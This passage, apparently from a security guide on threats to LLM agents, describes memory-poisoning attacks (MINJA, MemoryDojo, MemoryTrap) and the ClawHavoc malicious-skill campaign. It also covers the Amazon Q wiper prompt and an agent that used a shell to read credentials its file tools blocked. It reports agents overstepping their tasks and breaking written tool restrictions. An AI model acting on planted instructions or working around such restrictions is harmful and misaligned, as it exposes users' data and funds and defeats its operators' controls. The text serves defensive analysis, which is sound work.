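| Shared memory, kept for a year | 1,000 | 300 |
| Shared memory, four-week expiry | 80 | 24 |
| Separate memories, kept for a year | 100 | 30 |
| Separate memories, four-week expiry | 8 | 2.4 |

Together, the two limits cut the reach by more than 99%, but if retrievals are independent, the chance that at least one session retrieves the record is still 94% (1 − 0.7⁸). Expiry and separation therefore work well against harm that accumulates, such as months of biased recommendations, but do little against a single fraudulent payment. That calls for a limit on the payment itself. Scoping records by task would also lower the chance of retrieval, since a search for train tickets would no longer return hotel discounts.

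Retrieval doesn't always lead to harm. In the basic MemoryDojo attacks, the agent pursued the attacker's goal in 14% to 24% of the sessions that retrieved the poison. At 24%, the 300 retrievals in the example would produce 72 harmful sessions.

The estimate assumes a constant chance of retrieval, but in MemoryDojo runs of up to 60 sessions, retrieval became rarer over time in most of the systems. Copies have the opposite effect, because a summary from week four carries a new date and can outlive the record it came from unless the design makes each summary inherit the earliest expiry date among its sources. The agent could also read the same blog again after the record expires.

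### Poisoning memory through ordinary queries

The attacker may be one of the agent's users. *Memory Injection Attacks on LLM Agents via Query-Only Interaction* (Dong, Xu and colleagues, 2025) tested agents that share one memory among all users. These agents store each query with the reasoning that answered it and retrieve the most similar past cases as examples for new queries. The attacker could not edit the memory or other users' queries.

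In the medical version of the MINJA attack, the attacker asks questions about one patient and adds a false explanation that the patient's data is now under another patient's number. The agent follows the explanation and stores its reasoning in memory. The attacker then asks similar questions with less and less of the explanation, and the agent keeps making the substitution because it copies its stored cases. Eventually the memory contains ordinary-looking questions paired with corrupted reasoning. When someone else asks about the first patient, the agent retrieves these cases and looks up the wrong patient.

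Dong and colleagues attacked a medical-records agent running on GPT-4, and shopping and question-answering agents running on GPT-4 and GPT-4o. For each substitution, they mixed 10 or 15 attack queries with 30 or 50 harmless ones. On average, 98.2% of the attack queries and 76.8% of the victims' later queries produced the reasoning the attackers intended. The rate for victims' queries ranged from 57% for swapping patients to 99% for swapping products on GPT-4o.

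The test conditions favored the attacker. The memories started with four records or none, and two of the three agents stored every answer without anyone judging it. Raising the number of harmless queries from 25 to 100 cut the success rate for swapping patients from 69% to 31%, although the rate stayed above 80% in the two other settings tested. The models are also old, so the percentages are weak evidence about current agents, but the method depends mainly on the shared memory and on agents copying past cases.

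### What happens after the write

MemoryDojo uses newer models and gives the attacker less contact with the agent. The attacker adds text to a single tool result, and ordinary tasks then continue. The benchmark has 155 sequences of sessions involving office work, travel, banking and workplace messaging. Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues ran them on five memory systems with GPT-5.6-Luna as the agent, and used a language model to judge which records were poisoned. They had GPT-5.6-Sol tune the hostile text to each memory system in a separate test environment.

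The table shows percentages of all sessions after the attack. For the last column, the agent worked on several kinds of task and began with about 50 harmless earlier conversations in memory.

| Memory system | Retrieved the poison, basic text | Pursued the attacker's goal, basic text | Pursued the goal, tuned text | Pursued the goal, mixed tasks and fuller memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A-MEM | 90% | 21% | 44% | 5% |
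| Graphiti | 33% | 8% | 9% | 2% |
| Letta | 65% | 15% | 46% | 0% |
| Mem0 | 57% | 8% | 21% | 3% |
| Memora | 86% | 20% | 30% | 5% |

The choice of memory system clearly matters, but the ranking varies too much across tests to identify a safe one. Letta did worst against tuned attack text and best when its memory already held other conversations. Tests that start from an empty memory probably exaggerate the danger to an established agent. But a low rate per session can still affect many users. With other conversations already in memory, Memora's agent pursued the attacker's goal in only 5% of later sessions, but those sessions were spread across 45% of the runs.

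Testing only the session in which the agent reads the hostile text can also understate the risk. With tuned text and A-MEM, the attack succeeded in 19% of those first sessions and in 44% of later ones. The benchmark did not test defenses.

### MemoryTrap: an installer that rewrote an agent's memory

In 2026, Idan Habler and Amy Chang of Cisco disclosed MemoryTrap, an attack on Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. Claude Code keeps notes in files on the user's computer. The version they tested loaded the first 200 lines of these files into its system prompt, which holds its standing instructions.

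The attack begins when a user asks the agent to set up a project that someone else wrote. The agent offers to install the software packages the project needs, and the user approves. Packages can run a script during installation, a normal feature that attackers have long abused. In the demonstration, the script overwrote the agent's memory for every project and changed a global setting so that the attacker's text entered the context before every prompt. It also set automatic memory to turn back on at each start, in case the user had disabled it. When the researchers asked the poisoned agent where to keep a secret key, it recommended a source file stored with the project's code and gave no warning.

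A filter on what the agent saves would not have helped, because the script wrote to the memory files directly. An attacker who can run a script with the user's access can already do a lot of damage, but the memory files let the attacker influence sessions long after the script has finished.

Anthropic responded by removing user memories from the system prompt in version 2.1.50. This gives a poisoned file less authority but doesn't stop a script from overwriting it. According to Cisco, Anthropic considers the user of the machine fully trusted, including scripts that run as that user, and holds users responsible for vetting the packages they install. That boundary is reasonable for an experienced developer but weaker when the agent proposes the installation and the user simply agrees, so the threat model should specify who checks the packages.

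### Attacks that single steps don't reveal

Homeland Security News Wire's *AI Agents Can Now Remember and Hackers Can "Poison" Their Memories* is a researcher's account of work with Hadis Karimipour at the University of Calgary. They examined 2,614 simulated attack sequences against agents with memory, covering chain poisoning, policy rewriting, backdoor triggering and slow drift. A backdoor does nothing until its trigger appears, and slow drift spreads a change over many steps that each look normal. Both could evade evaluations that assessed one step at a time, and became apparent only in later interactions.

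*A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) gives a more general reason for such failures. The injection looks like a normal write to memory and the exploitation looks like a normal read, so no single session contains evidence of both. An investigator needs logs that connect a write in one session to its use in another. The Calgary simulations show that step-by-step checks can fail in this way, but not how often real attacks would get past them.

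### Checking records before they enter memory

Microsoft describes several controls that its Microsoft 365 Copilot assistant applies when writing to memory. Classifiers look for prompt injection and remove it before anything is saved, another check compares each explicit memory write with what the user intended, and an audit log records when a memory changes. Microsoft reports no success rates for these controls. Forcepoint proposes scoring each new record for risk, then rejecting risky records, quarantining them, or asking the user to confirm them.

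Dong and colleagues tested a simple detector by having GPT-4o inspect the queries used in their own attack. A prompt written for the patient-swapping attack flagged 131 of 135 malicious queries, but the same approach caught none of the 135 in the shopping test. A general prompt to flag anything risky caught 53 of the shopping queries, but on one of the medical databases it also flagged 34 of 50 harmless queries, which would make the agent close to unusable.

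Even a much better detector would have trouble with records that are harmful only in combination. *MemPoison* (Gao, Xia and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark with the same name as the attack on summarizers, includes fragments that look plausible separately but cause harm when the agent retrieves them together. *MemIncept* automates a similar attack with sets of harmless-looking queries. A person approving records one at a time would have the same problem and would probably stop reading the requests closely after the first few dozen.

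### Tracing where a memory came from

A provenance label on the false discount would show that it came from a blog. The label is easy to lose when the agent writes a summary, because the agent is the summary's author. A digital signature on the summary would confirm that the agent wrote it, even if every fact in it came from a hostile page.

*MemLineage* (Ouyang and Hou, 2026) tracks which earlier memory records influenced each new one and gives each link a weight for its strength. A new record counts as untrusted if it traces back to outside content through a chain of links whose weights are all above a chosen threshold. The agent can still recall an untrusted record, but a check in ordinary code blocks sensitive actions, such as payments, that depend on it.

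Ouyang and Hou simulated three kinds of memory poisoning. All three succeeded without a defense, signatures alone stopped one, and MemLineage stopped all three while adding less than a millisecond per operation. In a separate banking test with a deliberately vulnerable setup, MemLineage reduced successful attacks from six of six to zero. Under the default setup, only one of the six succeeded even without a defense, so part of the protection there came from the model.

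These results are promising but come from easy conditions. The three-attack simulation used fixed attacks and no real language model, and Ouyang and Hou leave adaptive attacks to future work. The threshold is also hard to set. When they simulated links that weaken with each summary, a threshold of 0.30 was low enough after one summary, but after five it had to be 0.10 or less. A lower threshold will tend to mark more legitimate memories as untrusted. The strongest of their three methods for weighting links needs access to the model's internals, which customers of a hosted model usually don't have.

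MemLineage also labels users' prompts as trusted. Ouyang and Hou say it addresses attacks like MINJA, but it is unclear how its labels would stop an attacker who is a user, unless each user also has a separate memory.

### Comparing memories with one another

A-MemGuard looks for disagreement among memories instead of tracing their origin. According to *Forgetting is Not Always Bad* (2026), it compares the reasoning that each retrieved memory leads to, flags memories whose reasoning diverges from the rest, and saves these failures as lessons for later. *A Systematic Survey* reports that it stops more than 95% of attacks and reduces throughput by about 15%. However, the survey says the comparison happens before a memory is written, not after it is retrieved, so its figures need checking against the original tests.

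The method depends on most memories being genuine. *Your Agent's Memories Are Not Its Own* (2026) describes an attack called FARMA that floods memory with consistent forged entries until they become the consensus. The paper also proposes a rival defense, so its authors have some interest in the result, but the weakness follows from the method's design. MINJA likewise plants many similar records about its victim.

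There is also nothing to compare when a search returns only one record. The version of A-MemGuard that *MemForm* (2026) adapted for its benchmark skips validation in that case. The travel agent may well have only one record about a particular hotel, and this version would then let the false discount through.

### What separation and expiry miss

Giving each user a separate memory removes the simplest form of MINJA, since one user's queries no longer supply examples for another's. Dong and colleagues correctly point out that an attacker could still take over the victim's account, but that is much harder than typing questions into one's own. Separate memories don't protect against hostile web pages, which can poison each user's memory independently.

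Expiring memory records doesn't stop an attacker who can write to shared memory at any time, because the attacker can plant a record shortly before the victim's session, as Dong and colleagues point out. Expiry also deletes useful records, such as a traveler's dietary needs. A sensible compromise is to keep facts that the user has confirmed and let unconfirmed claims from outside sources expire quickly. This is harder when agents curate their own memory in response to feedback, because they may keep a poisoned record longer if it seems to help.

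### Attacks outside the laboratory

Most of the evidence on memory poisoning comes from researchers attacking their own test systems. David Kasabji, head of threat intelligence at the security company Conscia, says in IT Pro's *What is memory poisoning and who is at risk?* that attackers are not yet using the technique widely. He thinks this gives organizations time to prepare.

A commercial version already exists, though. In February 2026, Microsoft reported that it had reviewed web addresses in email traffic over 60 days and found 50 distinct prompts, from 31 companies, designed to plant promotional messages in AI assistants' memories. The companies hid the prompts behind buttons offering to summarize a page. Clicking a button opened the user's assistant with a prompt already filled in, containing both a request for the summary and an instruction to remember the company as a trusted source.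 Ready-made tools for adding such buttons are freely available.

Microsoft counted attempts, and their effectiveness varied between assistants and over time. The companies were all legitimate businesses looking for customers, but the method would work equally well for a fake booking service. A victim might never connect a bad recommendation with a button clicked weeks earlier, so the lack of reported thefts is only modestly reassuring. Companies can look for the known form of the attack by searching their email and web logs for links that open an AI assistant with a prompt telling it to remember something.

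## Design: how tools are defined and what they may do

A false memory causes harm only when the agent acts on it, and an agent acts through its tools. The team that designs those tools therefore decides how much a fooled model can do.

### Broad and narrow tools

Tool abstraction is the choice of what a tool lets the agent do, how broad it is and how the team describes it to the model. A customer-service agent that handles refunds could have a shell, which runs any command it receives, or a browser logged in to the payment system. It could instead have a single tool that drafts a refund of up to $50. The model composes the whole action when it uses the shell, but supplies only an order number and an amount when it uses the refund tool. Code written in advance then checks the order, rejects any amount above $50 and leaves the draft for an employee to approve.

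Even a narrow tool may need a limit on its total use. If the refund tool paid out without approval, an attacker could trigger 200 refunds of $49 and take $9,800 without exceeding the $50 limit per refund.

Broad tools remain common because they spare teams from predicting every task. A coding agent with a shell, for example, can run any program a developer can. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) also warns that controls which obstruct legitimate work can lead people to use less governed alternatives.

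But one broad tool can undo the restrictions on all the narrow ones. Simon Willison, who coined the term "prompt injection", describes an example in *30 posts tagged "lethal-trifecta"*, a collection on his blog. In November 2025, PromptArmor demonstrated an attack on Antigravity, Google's coding environment. Antigravity's file-reading tools could not open files that the project kept out of its shared code, including one that held cloud credentials. After reading a hostile web page, an agent tried those tools, failed, and used a shell command to read the credentials file instead.

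Narrow tools can also do more than their designers expect. Anthropic's Claude assistant has a tool for fetching web pages, which at first accepted only addresses that the user had typed, that a search had returned or that appeared in a page it had already fetched, so an attacker could not simply tell Claude to add private data to an address and visit it. Ayush Paul got around this with a website that had a link for each letter of the alphabet. The site told Claude to find the user's profile by following the links letter by letter, and its logs recorded the letters of the user's name, home city and employer. The attack worked because an outsider could see which links Claude chose, and any visible choice can carry information. Anthropic has since stopped the tool from following links in fetched pages.

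### Tool descriptions as input

The model learns about a tool from its name, description and argument schema (the values the tool accepts), which all appear as text in the context. The survey *LLM agents security duality* (2026) points out that agents rely on this text to select tools and fill in their arguments, so an attacker who inserts or alters tool documentation can steer an agent towards a malicious resource. A supplier can also change a description after a company has approved the tool.

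Poorly worded tool names and descriptions can cause harm without an attacker. For example, an AI travel agent might have tools called "book" and "reserve", only one of which charges the card immediately. If each has only a one-line description, the model may choose the wrong one.

Descriptions are also a weak place to put restrictions. Suppose only the refund tool's description requires the customer to have returned the item, while the tool's code enforces the $50 limit. A persuasive customer may get the model to ignore the return requirement, but the code will still reject any refund over $50. A threat model should therefore record which restrictions the code enforces and which appear only in text.

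### The confused deputy

David C's advice to treat the model as a confusable deputy refers to a problem that Hardy described in 1988 for ordinary programs. *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security* (2026) defines it for agents. Let R be the set of all permitted pairs of a party and a resource. An agent acts as a confused deputy when it accesses a target for a user although

(user, target) ∉ R and (agent, target) ∈ R

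In the paper's example, an employee without access to the personnel database asks an agent for everyone's salary. The agent has access for its administrative work, so it runs the query. To prevent this, the agent should act with the permissions of the person asking.

That remedy doesn't help when the attacker is a third party. *Silent Egress* (2026) studies agents that fetch web pages containing instructions to send data elsewhere. The user may be entitled to see that data, in which case the condition above does not hold, but the agent still misuses its access on the attacker's behalf because it misjudges what the user intended.

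An agent can also misuse valid access when nobody is attacking. In an example from OpenAI, an invoice agent notices that a document-signing subscription is about to lapse and tries to renew it so it can keep working. The vendor and amount may be within its limits, but renewal means signing a contract, which was not part of its task. OpenAI recommends limiting an agent's authority to its task and requiring separate approval for new commitments.

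*The Stochastic Deputy* (2026) explains why older remedies are not enough. They either pass the deputy an unforgeable reference to whatever it may use or teach it to check whose authority it is exercising. Both assume that the deputy can reliably tell instructions from data, which a language model cannot do. The paper therefore recommends moving authority out of the model's control. In the refund tool, for instance, the surrounding program could take the customer's identity from the login session, and the tool would have no argument that lets the model name another customer.

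### Safe tools in harmful combinations

*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) traces one failure across several components. A user asks a coordinating agent to summarize the invoices in an inbox, and one message contains text requesting a payment. The coordinating agent passes this request to a finance agent without mentioning that the job was read-only. The finance agent's tool receives a valid credential and makes the payment. The payment service can verify who called it but cannot detect that a stranger's email led to the call.

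Actions that are harmless alone can cause harm when chained, and Chen and colleagues list this as a distinct kind of failure in *Clawed and Dangerous*. For example, a reviewer who looked separately at tools for reading mail, delegating work and paying invoices would probably approve each one. OpenAI advises testing tools in combination as well as alone, but the number of combinations grows quickly. Ten tools form 45 pairs and 120 groups of three. Two well-known design rules reduce this work by giving each tool a few labels and forbidding certain sets of labels.

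### The lethal trifecta

Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, warns against combining three properties in one agent: access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and the ability to communicate externally. An attacker can place instructions in the content that tell the agent to collect the data and send it to the attacker. Since nobody can reliably stop a model from following such instructions, Willison recommends removing at least one of the three.

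A single product can give an agent all the access an attacker needs to steal private data. GitHub's official tool server let an agent read private code, publicly propose code changes, and read public bug reports, which anyone can write. An attacker could file a bug report and use it to make the agent publish the private code.

Willison (2025) acknowledges in *New prompt injection papers* that the trifecta covers only data theft. For example, the rule permits an assistant that can read incoming email and delete messages but cannot contact anyone outside, because no data can leave. A stranger's email could still cause that assistant to empty the inbox.

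Designers can also easily overlook ways for an agent to leak data. Microsoft's Copilot Cowork could send messages to the user's own inbox without approval. Those messages could contain images hosted on outside websites, so opening one could send data to an attacker. Anthropic's Claude Cowork could by default contact only a short list of domains, including the one for Anthropic's own API. PromptArmor used hostile text containing an attacker's access key to make the agent upload the user's files to the attacker's Anthropic account.

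Since June 2026, OpenAI has offered a Lockdown Mode for ChatGPT that limits outgoing network requests. Willison approves of the mode because its limits don't depend on a model's judgment. OpenAI acknowledges that hostile text can still reach ChatGPT in this mode and make its answers wrong.

### The Rule of Two

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) extends the trifecta to actions that change something. Until someone finds a reliable way to detect and refuse prompt injection, Meta says, an agent should have no more than two of these properties within a session:

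- A: it can process untrustworthy inputs.
- B: it has access to sensitive systems or private data.
- C: it can change state or communicate externally.

An agent that needs all of them should not run autonomously. It needs a person's approval or some other reliable check. Meta applies the rule to an email assistant, and each of the permitted designs still leaves some danger:

| Properties | Meta's restriction on the assistant | A remaining danger |
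|---|---|---|
| A and B | It sends mail only to trusted recipients, or after a person has checked the draft | A hostile email makes it give the user a false summary |
| A and C | It has no sensitive data or systems, as in a test environment | It damages something that the team wrongly thought unimportant |
| B and C | It reads mail only from trusted senders | An attacker writes from a friend's hijacked account |

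Meta's original diagram labeled the pairing of A and C "safe". Willison objected that untrusted input combined with the ability to change things can do harm even without private data. Mick Ayzenberg, a security researcher at Meta, replied that B includes any sensitive system, so an agent without B can only change things that don't matter to its user's security. Meta also changed the label to "lower risk". Ayzenberg's reading makes the rule more coherent, but the rule then depends on a team recognizing which systems are sensitive. For example, a company may not consider its public help page sensitive, but an agent that reads a hostile document could post a scammer's phone number there.

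Persistent memory creates another gap because the rule applies to one session at a time. Suppose the travel agent researches hotels in a session with A and C but no access to company systems, and saves the false discount. The next day, in a session with B and C, it retrieves the record and pays the fraudulent booking service without reading any web pages. Each session satisfies the rule if the team counts the agent's memory as trusted. The team should treat any memory derived from outside content as an untrustworthy input, which gives the later session all three properties.

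Meta's example of a travel assistant has A and B, and a person confirms every reservation or payment. Meta concedes that people may confirm without thinking. Anthropic measured how often this happens in a study of 1,053 paid developers who used Claude Code. Partway through each session, the study replaced one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the developers refused it. Anthropic says that auto mode, in which the software decides whether to allow an action, would have blocked 89% of these commands. Anthropic had a commercial interest in that comparison because it was making auto mode the default, but the developers' refusal rate is low enough to cast doubt on any design that relies on frequent approvals.

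Neither rule covers an agent's own mistakes, as Meta also acknowledges. OpenAI's invoice agent could make its unwanted renewal even if it had only properties B and C.

### Keeping the plan away from untrusted data

Another approach lets an agent process hostile text but prevents that text from changing its plan. Willison (2023), in *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants*, proposed a version that uses two models. The privileged model can request tools but never sees untrusted content. The quarantined model reads untrusted content but has no tools. A controller, which is ordinary code, passes material between them. When a user asks for a summary of the latest email, the process is:

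1. The controller gives the request to the privileged model, which asks for the email.
2. The controller fetches the email and stores it under a name such as VAR1. The privileged model sees only the name.
3. The privileged model asks for a summary of VAR1. The controller sends the actual text to the quarantined model and stores the answer as VAR2.
4. The privileged model tells the controller to show VAR2 to the user.

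A command hidden in the email can distort the summary, but it cannot reach the model that controls the tools. The controller may pass on an answer from the quarantined model only if it can verify the answer, for example by checking that it is one of a few fixed categories.

Willison called his own solution "pretty bad". It is complicated to build, and a single error that leaks untrusted text to the privileged model removes the protection. The summary could also persuade the user to copy private data into a hostile website.

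*CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks* (Willison, 2025) explains a further flaw that researchers at Google DeepMind found. A user asks the agent to send Bob the document he requested at the last meeting, and says that Bob's address is in the meeting notes. The quarantined model has to extract the address from the notes. If an attacker has added text to them, the model may return the attacker's address instead. The agent then follows its plan exactly and sends the document to the wrong person.

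DeepMind's system, CaMeL (Capabilities for Machine Learning), keeps the two models and adds checks on the data:

1. The privileged model reads only the user's request and writes the plan as a program in a restricted form of Python.
2. An interpreter, which is ordinary code, runs the program and calls the tools.
3. Where the program needs a fact from untrusted text, the quarantined model extracts it in a required format, such as an email address.
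4. The interpreter tags each value with its source and with who may read it. Values derived from that one inherit the tags.
5. Before a tool runs, the interpreter checks the tags against a policy. It might send an email to a known address immediately but ask the user about an address taken from the notes.

*CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) states that the separation prevents content from the environment from derailing the task, because the agent can make only the calls it planned before seeing that content. This holds as long as the quarantined model has no control over which steps run. The guarantee does not cover the values passed to those calls. *CaMeLoT* (2026) explains that an injection can still alter a variable's value, and the tags and policies have to catch any resulting harm.

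CaMeL would stop the most serious part of the original attack on the travel agent. The privileged model would never read the blog post, so it would not plan to download the library that the post recommends. The post could still influence which hotel the quarantined model selects. A policy could then block payments to vendors that the company hasn't approved, but someone would have to write that policy in advance.

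The guarantee also depends on what else the privileged model reads. If a team adds persistent memory or a supplier's tool descriptions to that model's context, untrusted text can enter the planning stage without passing through the quarantined model.

The tracking also has weaknesses. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) gives examples in which CaMeL fails to tag data. In one, the program skips a branch and CaMeL never tags the result, even though skipping the branch can reveal something about the data. CaMeL has no proof that its tracking catches every such flow, and the CaMeL paper calls formalization a "crucial direction" for later work.

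The separation requires users to write and maintain policies and approve exceptions. A plan fixed in advance also suits tasks with predictable steps, such as "Send Bob the document", better than tasks like finding the cause of a software fault, where the next step may depend on what each file contains. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) reports that CaMeL was substantially more secure than several simpler defenses on AgentDojo, a benchmark for prompt injection, with a "comparatively modest" loss of usefulness. It predicts that this loss will shrink as models get better at planning and writing code. The comparison doesn't show how many of a team's own tasks would fail, so the team would have to run them with and without the separation.

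Adoption of CaMeL and the dual-model pattern seems very limited. In a 2026 SC Media article, a writer at the security company Sophos says that no mainstream agent software uses either, citing Claude Code, Cursor, GitHub Copilot Agent and Gemini CLI as examples. Sophos sells security products, and the article recommends controls that companies can apply sooner, so an independent survey would be more convincing. One of those controls is a sealed tool, where the agent chooses only the tool and its parameters, and a separate program makes the network call in a fixed form. The writer found no project that fully provides this either.

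### Relying on the model to respect restrictions

Most agents therefore depend at least partly on the model to obey written limits on its tools. *ASTRA* (Hazan, Mathov and colleagues, 2025) tested how well models do this by simulating 10 agents, including a coding assistant, a delivery drone and a travel agent. The simulations used 37 tools and 53 written restrictions, such as a ban on emailing anyone outside the company. The tools returned prepared responses, some containing hostile instructions.

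Each agent faced 14 attacks, making 140 in total. About a third asked for something forbidden or invalid. The others added pressure or deception, such as false urgency, a bribe or a claim to be the developer. The researchers counted an attack as successful if the agent broke a restriction, misused a tool, obeyed instructions in a tool's response or revealed its own instructions or tool definitions.

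Thirteen open models blocked between 24% and 89% of the ASTRA attacks. Neither size nor general safety training was a good guide to how many a model would block. A Granite model with 2 billion parameters blocked 88%, while a Llama model with 8 billion blocked 54%. The three Llama models resisted 92% to 98% of ordinary jailbreaks but blocked only 35% to 54% of the ASTRA attacks. Across all 13 models, the two scores had a correlation of −0.38, which could easily be chance in such a small sample. The Llama results still show that a model can reliably refuse harmful requests, such as how to build a bomb, while ignoring a company's rule about email.

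All 13 models were small, with 1 to 8 billion parameters, so their scores are weak evidence about the strongest current models. The score also counts only blocked attacks, and each scenario had one legitimate request, too few to show whether a cautious model would refuse useful work.

Results for newer models look much better. Anthropic commissioned Trajectory Labs to test Claude Code in July 2026 with 72 indirect prompt injection scenarios that Anthropic had not seen. None of the 720 attempts succeeded against Claude Fable 5, Opus 5 or Sonnet 5 in auto mode. Zero successes in 720 independent attempts would be consistent with a true success rate of up to about 0.4%, but repeated attempts at one scenario are not independent. Counting only the 72 scenarios, the rate could be as high as about 4%. The test also measured the models together with auto mode's checks, so it doesn't show how well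 the models would respect restrictions without those checks.

Willison wants more independent confirmation. He describes a software package whose instructions tell developers to run a malicious helper program before the tests. Running it looks like an ordinary part of the job, and he doubts that any version of auto mode could prevent this. He prefers to run agents where they have no data or tools that could cause harm if someone misdirects them.

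## Deployment: models, skills and tool servers from outside suppliers

The team that deploys an agent usually writes only a small part of it. A company setting up a travel-booking agent might rent the model from one supplier, take the program that runs the agent's loop from another, and install a free fare-comparison skill that an unknown developer published last week. Any of these suppliers could introduce a weakness, and most can change their component after the company has approved it.

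### What an installed agent depends on

| Component | Who usually supplies and updates it | What a buyer can check |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | A model company, which may also host it | The version name and the model's behavior in the buyer's own tests |
| Agent framework | A software company or open-source project | The release's origin, its known vulnerabilities and any public source code |
| Code packages | Many separate authors, through package registries | Exact versions, checksums and known vulnerabilities |
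| Skills | Companies and individuals, through skill registries | Every file in the package, but not what it downloads later |
| Tool servers | Companies and individuals, who can change a remote server at any time | The tool descriptions, and the code if the server runs locally |
| Prompt templates | Framework authors and public collections | The whole text and every change to it |

Documents and tools that the agent finds while working, and skills that it writes for itself, need separate checks.

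A model with a backdoor can pass every test that doesn't contain its trigger. Skills are also hard to check. A skill is usually a folder built around a file named SKILL.md, which opens with a name and description. The agent reads these first and loads the full instructions when a task seems to match. Badhe, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Survey of Agentic Skills*, rate skills as only partly verifiable before use. The effect of a skill's written instructions depends on the model and the situation, whereas a tool's schema fixes what the tool accepts.

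### Harm without malicious code

Ordinary supply-chain checks look for malicious code and package versions with publicly known vulnerabilities. These checks are incomplete for agents because a component can also cause harm through the text the model reads.

A skill named money-radar claimed to compare banks, brokers and cryptocurrency exchanges. According to Unit 42, the threat research team at Palo Alto Networks, the skill's instructions made the agent download a product list before answering any financial question and always use the referral links in that list. The publisher profited from the recommendations and could change them at any time after installation, without needing a virus or a software flaw.

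A study by Liu and colleagues traced 84.2% of the malicious behavior in confirmed malicious skills to the text in SKILL.md rather than to code, according to *Carried-Over and Agent-Native Threats in the Supply Chain of LLM Agent Skills* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2026). The text also influences which skill an agent chooses, so *Under the Hood of SKILL.md* (2026) treats a registry's rankings and its display of names and descriptions as part of the security boundary.

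In July 2025, an attacker got a harmful prompt into Amazon Q Developer, an established coding assistant from Amazon Web Services (AWS) that runs as a code editor extension. AWS's *Security Update for Amazon Q Developer Extension for Visual Studio Code* (2025) explains that an access token in the extension's build system had excessive permissions. The attacker used the token to add malicious code to the extension's public repository, and AWS's release process automatically included it in version 1.84.0. AWSInsider's *Formatting Flaw Foils Attempted Prompt Injection on Amazon Q* (2025) reports that the prompt in this code instructed the assistant to delete local files and cloud resources as part of a supposed cleanup.

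SC Media's *Amazon Q extension for VS Code reportedly injected with ‘wiper’ prompt* (2025) reports that the attacker claimed to have made a first submission on July 13, four days before the release. The extension had more than 964,000 installs across all versions. AWS's release process let the malicious code through, but customers escaped harm because the attacker had made a syntax error that, AWS found, kept the code from running. AWS replaced the release with version 1.85.0.

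### ClawHavoc

OpenClaw is an AI assistant that people run on their own computers, and ClawHub is its marketplace for skills. In early 2026, the security company Koi (2026) audited all 2,857 skills on ClawHub and judged 341 malicious. It attributed 335 of those to what seemed to be a single campaign, which it named ClawHavoc. The Hacker News (2026) reported the same counts in February. Koi sells security products, but it published the names of the skills so that others could check them.

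The ClawHavoc skills posed as cryptocurrency trackers, video tools and software updaters, and some had names that were slight misspellings of ClawHub. Their documentation looked professional but listed a fake prerequisite for users to download and run. On a Mac, running it installed Atomic Stealer, which copies passwords, browser data, private keys and cryptocurrency wallets. The malware came from outside the skill, so a scan of the skill's code could miss it.

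The six remaining malicious skills used other techniques. Two hid a backdoor among hundreds of lines of working code, and the backdoor ran whenever someone searched for a market. Another read an OpenClaw settings file containing credentials and sent the contents to an outsider.

By February 16, Koi had found 824 malicious skills among more than 10,700. The number of malicious skills had more than doubled, while their share had fallen from 12% to under 8%. Unit 42 cites a higher estimate of about 17% for the first few weeks, and *Under the Hood of SKILL.md* cites reports of up to 47%, which also count skills with security issues. The definitions differ too much for these figures to show a trend.

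### Flaws in skills from honest authors

A skill can be dangerous even if its author means no harm. Li and colleagues examined all 48,682 skills on ClawHub in March 2026, about 44% of which contained executable code. They considered only attacks in which a user had installed an honest author's skill and the attacker could do no more than plant text in outside content, such as an email the agent would read.

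They distinguish five exposure points. Outdated packages and flawed code carry over from ordinary software, and the others arise from how agents use skills:

1. The skill depends on a package version with a known vulnerability.
2. The skill's own code passes the agent's input to a function that runs commands.
3. SKILL.md contains a risky install instruction, such as downloading a script and running it unread. The model sees this text every time it uses the skill and may carry it out.
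4. The skill prints a password or key. Its output joins the agent's context, where a later prompt injection can make the agent reveal the secret.
5. The agent copies hostile text into the command that starts the skill, and the agent's own shell runs part of that text before the skill begins. The skill needs no flaw for this to happen.

An automated screen searched every skill for the problems in points 1 to 4. One researcher then reviewed all 3,428 cases from the four main detectors by hand, and another checked samples. The team also ran 40 flagged cases in a sandbox with harmless test payloads. They gave a live agent running on GPT-4o-mini 200 other skills with flagged code and had it read content containing hostile text.

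| Exposure point | Skills flagged | Skills confirmed | Attacks that worked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outdated package | 1,555 | 47 where the agent's input reaches the vulnerable function | 0 of 14 in the sandbox |
| Flaw in the skill's own code | 848 | 315 | 21 of 22 in the sandbox, 10 of 200 with the live agent |
| Risky install instruction in SKILL.md | 3,440 | About 910 | Not tested |
| Printed credential | 433 with evidence of a credential nearby | 22 | 3 of 4 in the sandbox |
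| The agent's own shell | Not applicable | Not applicable | 95 of 200 with the live agent |

About half of the 3,128 skills whose package versions the scanner could determine had a known vulnerability in a package. In 78% of these, at least one vulnerability was already public when the author published the skill. That share is 57% when counting only versions that the authors had pinned themselves. But an attacker working through the agent could reach the vulnerable function in only 47 skills, and three vulnerabilities accounted for 28 of those. A buyer who treats every scanner warning as equally urgent will spend most of their time on flaws that the agent can't trigger.

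Skill authors seldom fix these vulnerable packages. Six months later, 89% of the warnings that the researchers could recheck still applied. Authors had upgraded or removed the package in only 1.7% of cases, although 55% of the affected skills had a new version.

Flaws in a skill's own code are much easier to exploit once hostile input arrives. One corporate travel skill inserts city names, dates and passenger details into shell commands without checking them, and it stores login tokens and passengers' identity numbers on the same computer. An attacker could send a travel-approval email that gives a command as the destination. In the live tests, however, the agent's shell ran such a command before the skill's code started, and the commands documented in SKILL.md do not use the flawed code.

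The count of 315 depends partly on judgment. The second researcher independently labeled all 848 cases, and Cohen's kappa was 0.645, where 1 is full agreement. The labels differed mainly because it was often unclear whether the agent or its operator controlled a setting. The screen also missed some flaws, and a later scan of more types of JavaScript file added 32 confirmed skills.

Conventional scanners overlook install instructions. Li and colleagues estimate that 910 skills have a risky instruction in SKILL.md, while only about 40 have one in their installer scripts. The model might act on these instructions, but the researchers did not test how often it does. Printed credentials are rarer. The researchers confirmed 22 leaks, and a sample suggests that there are about 125 more.

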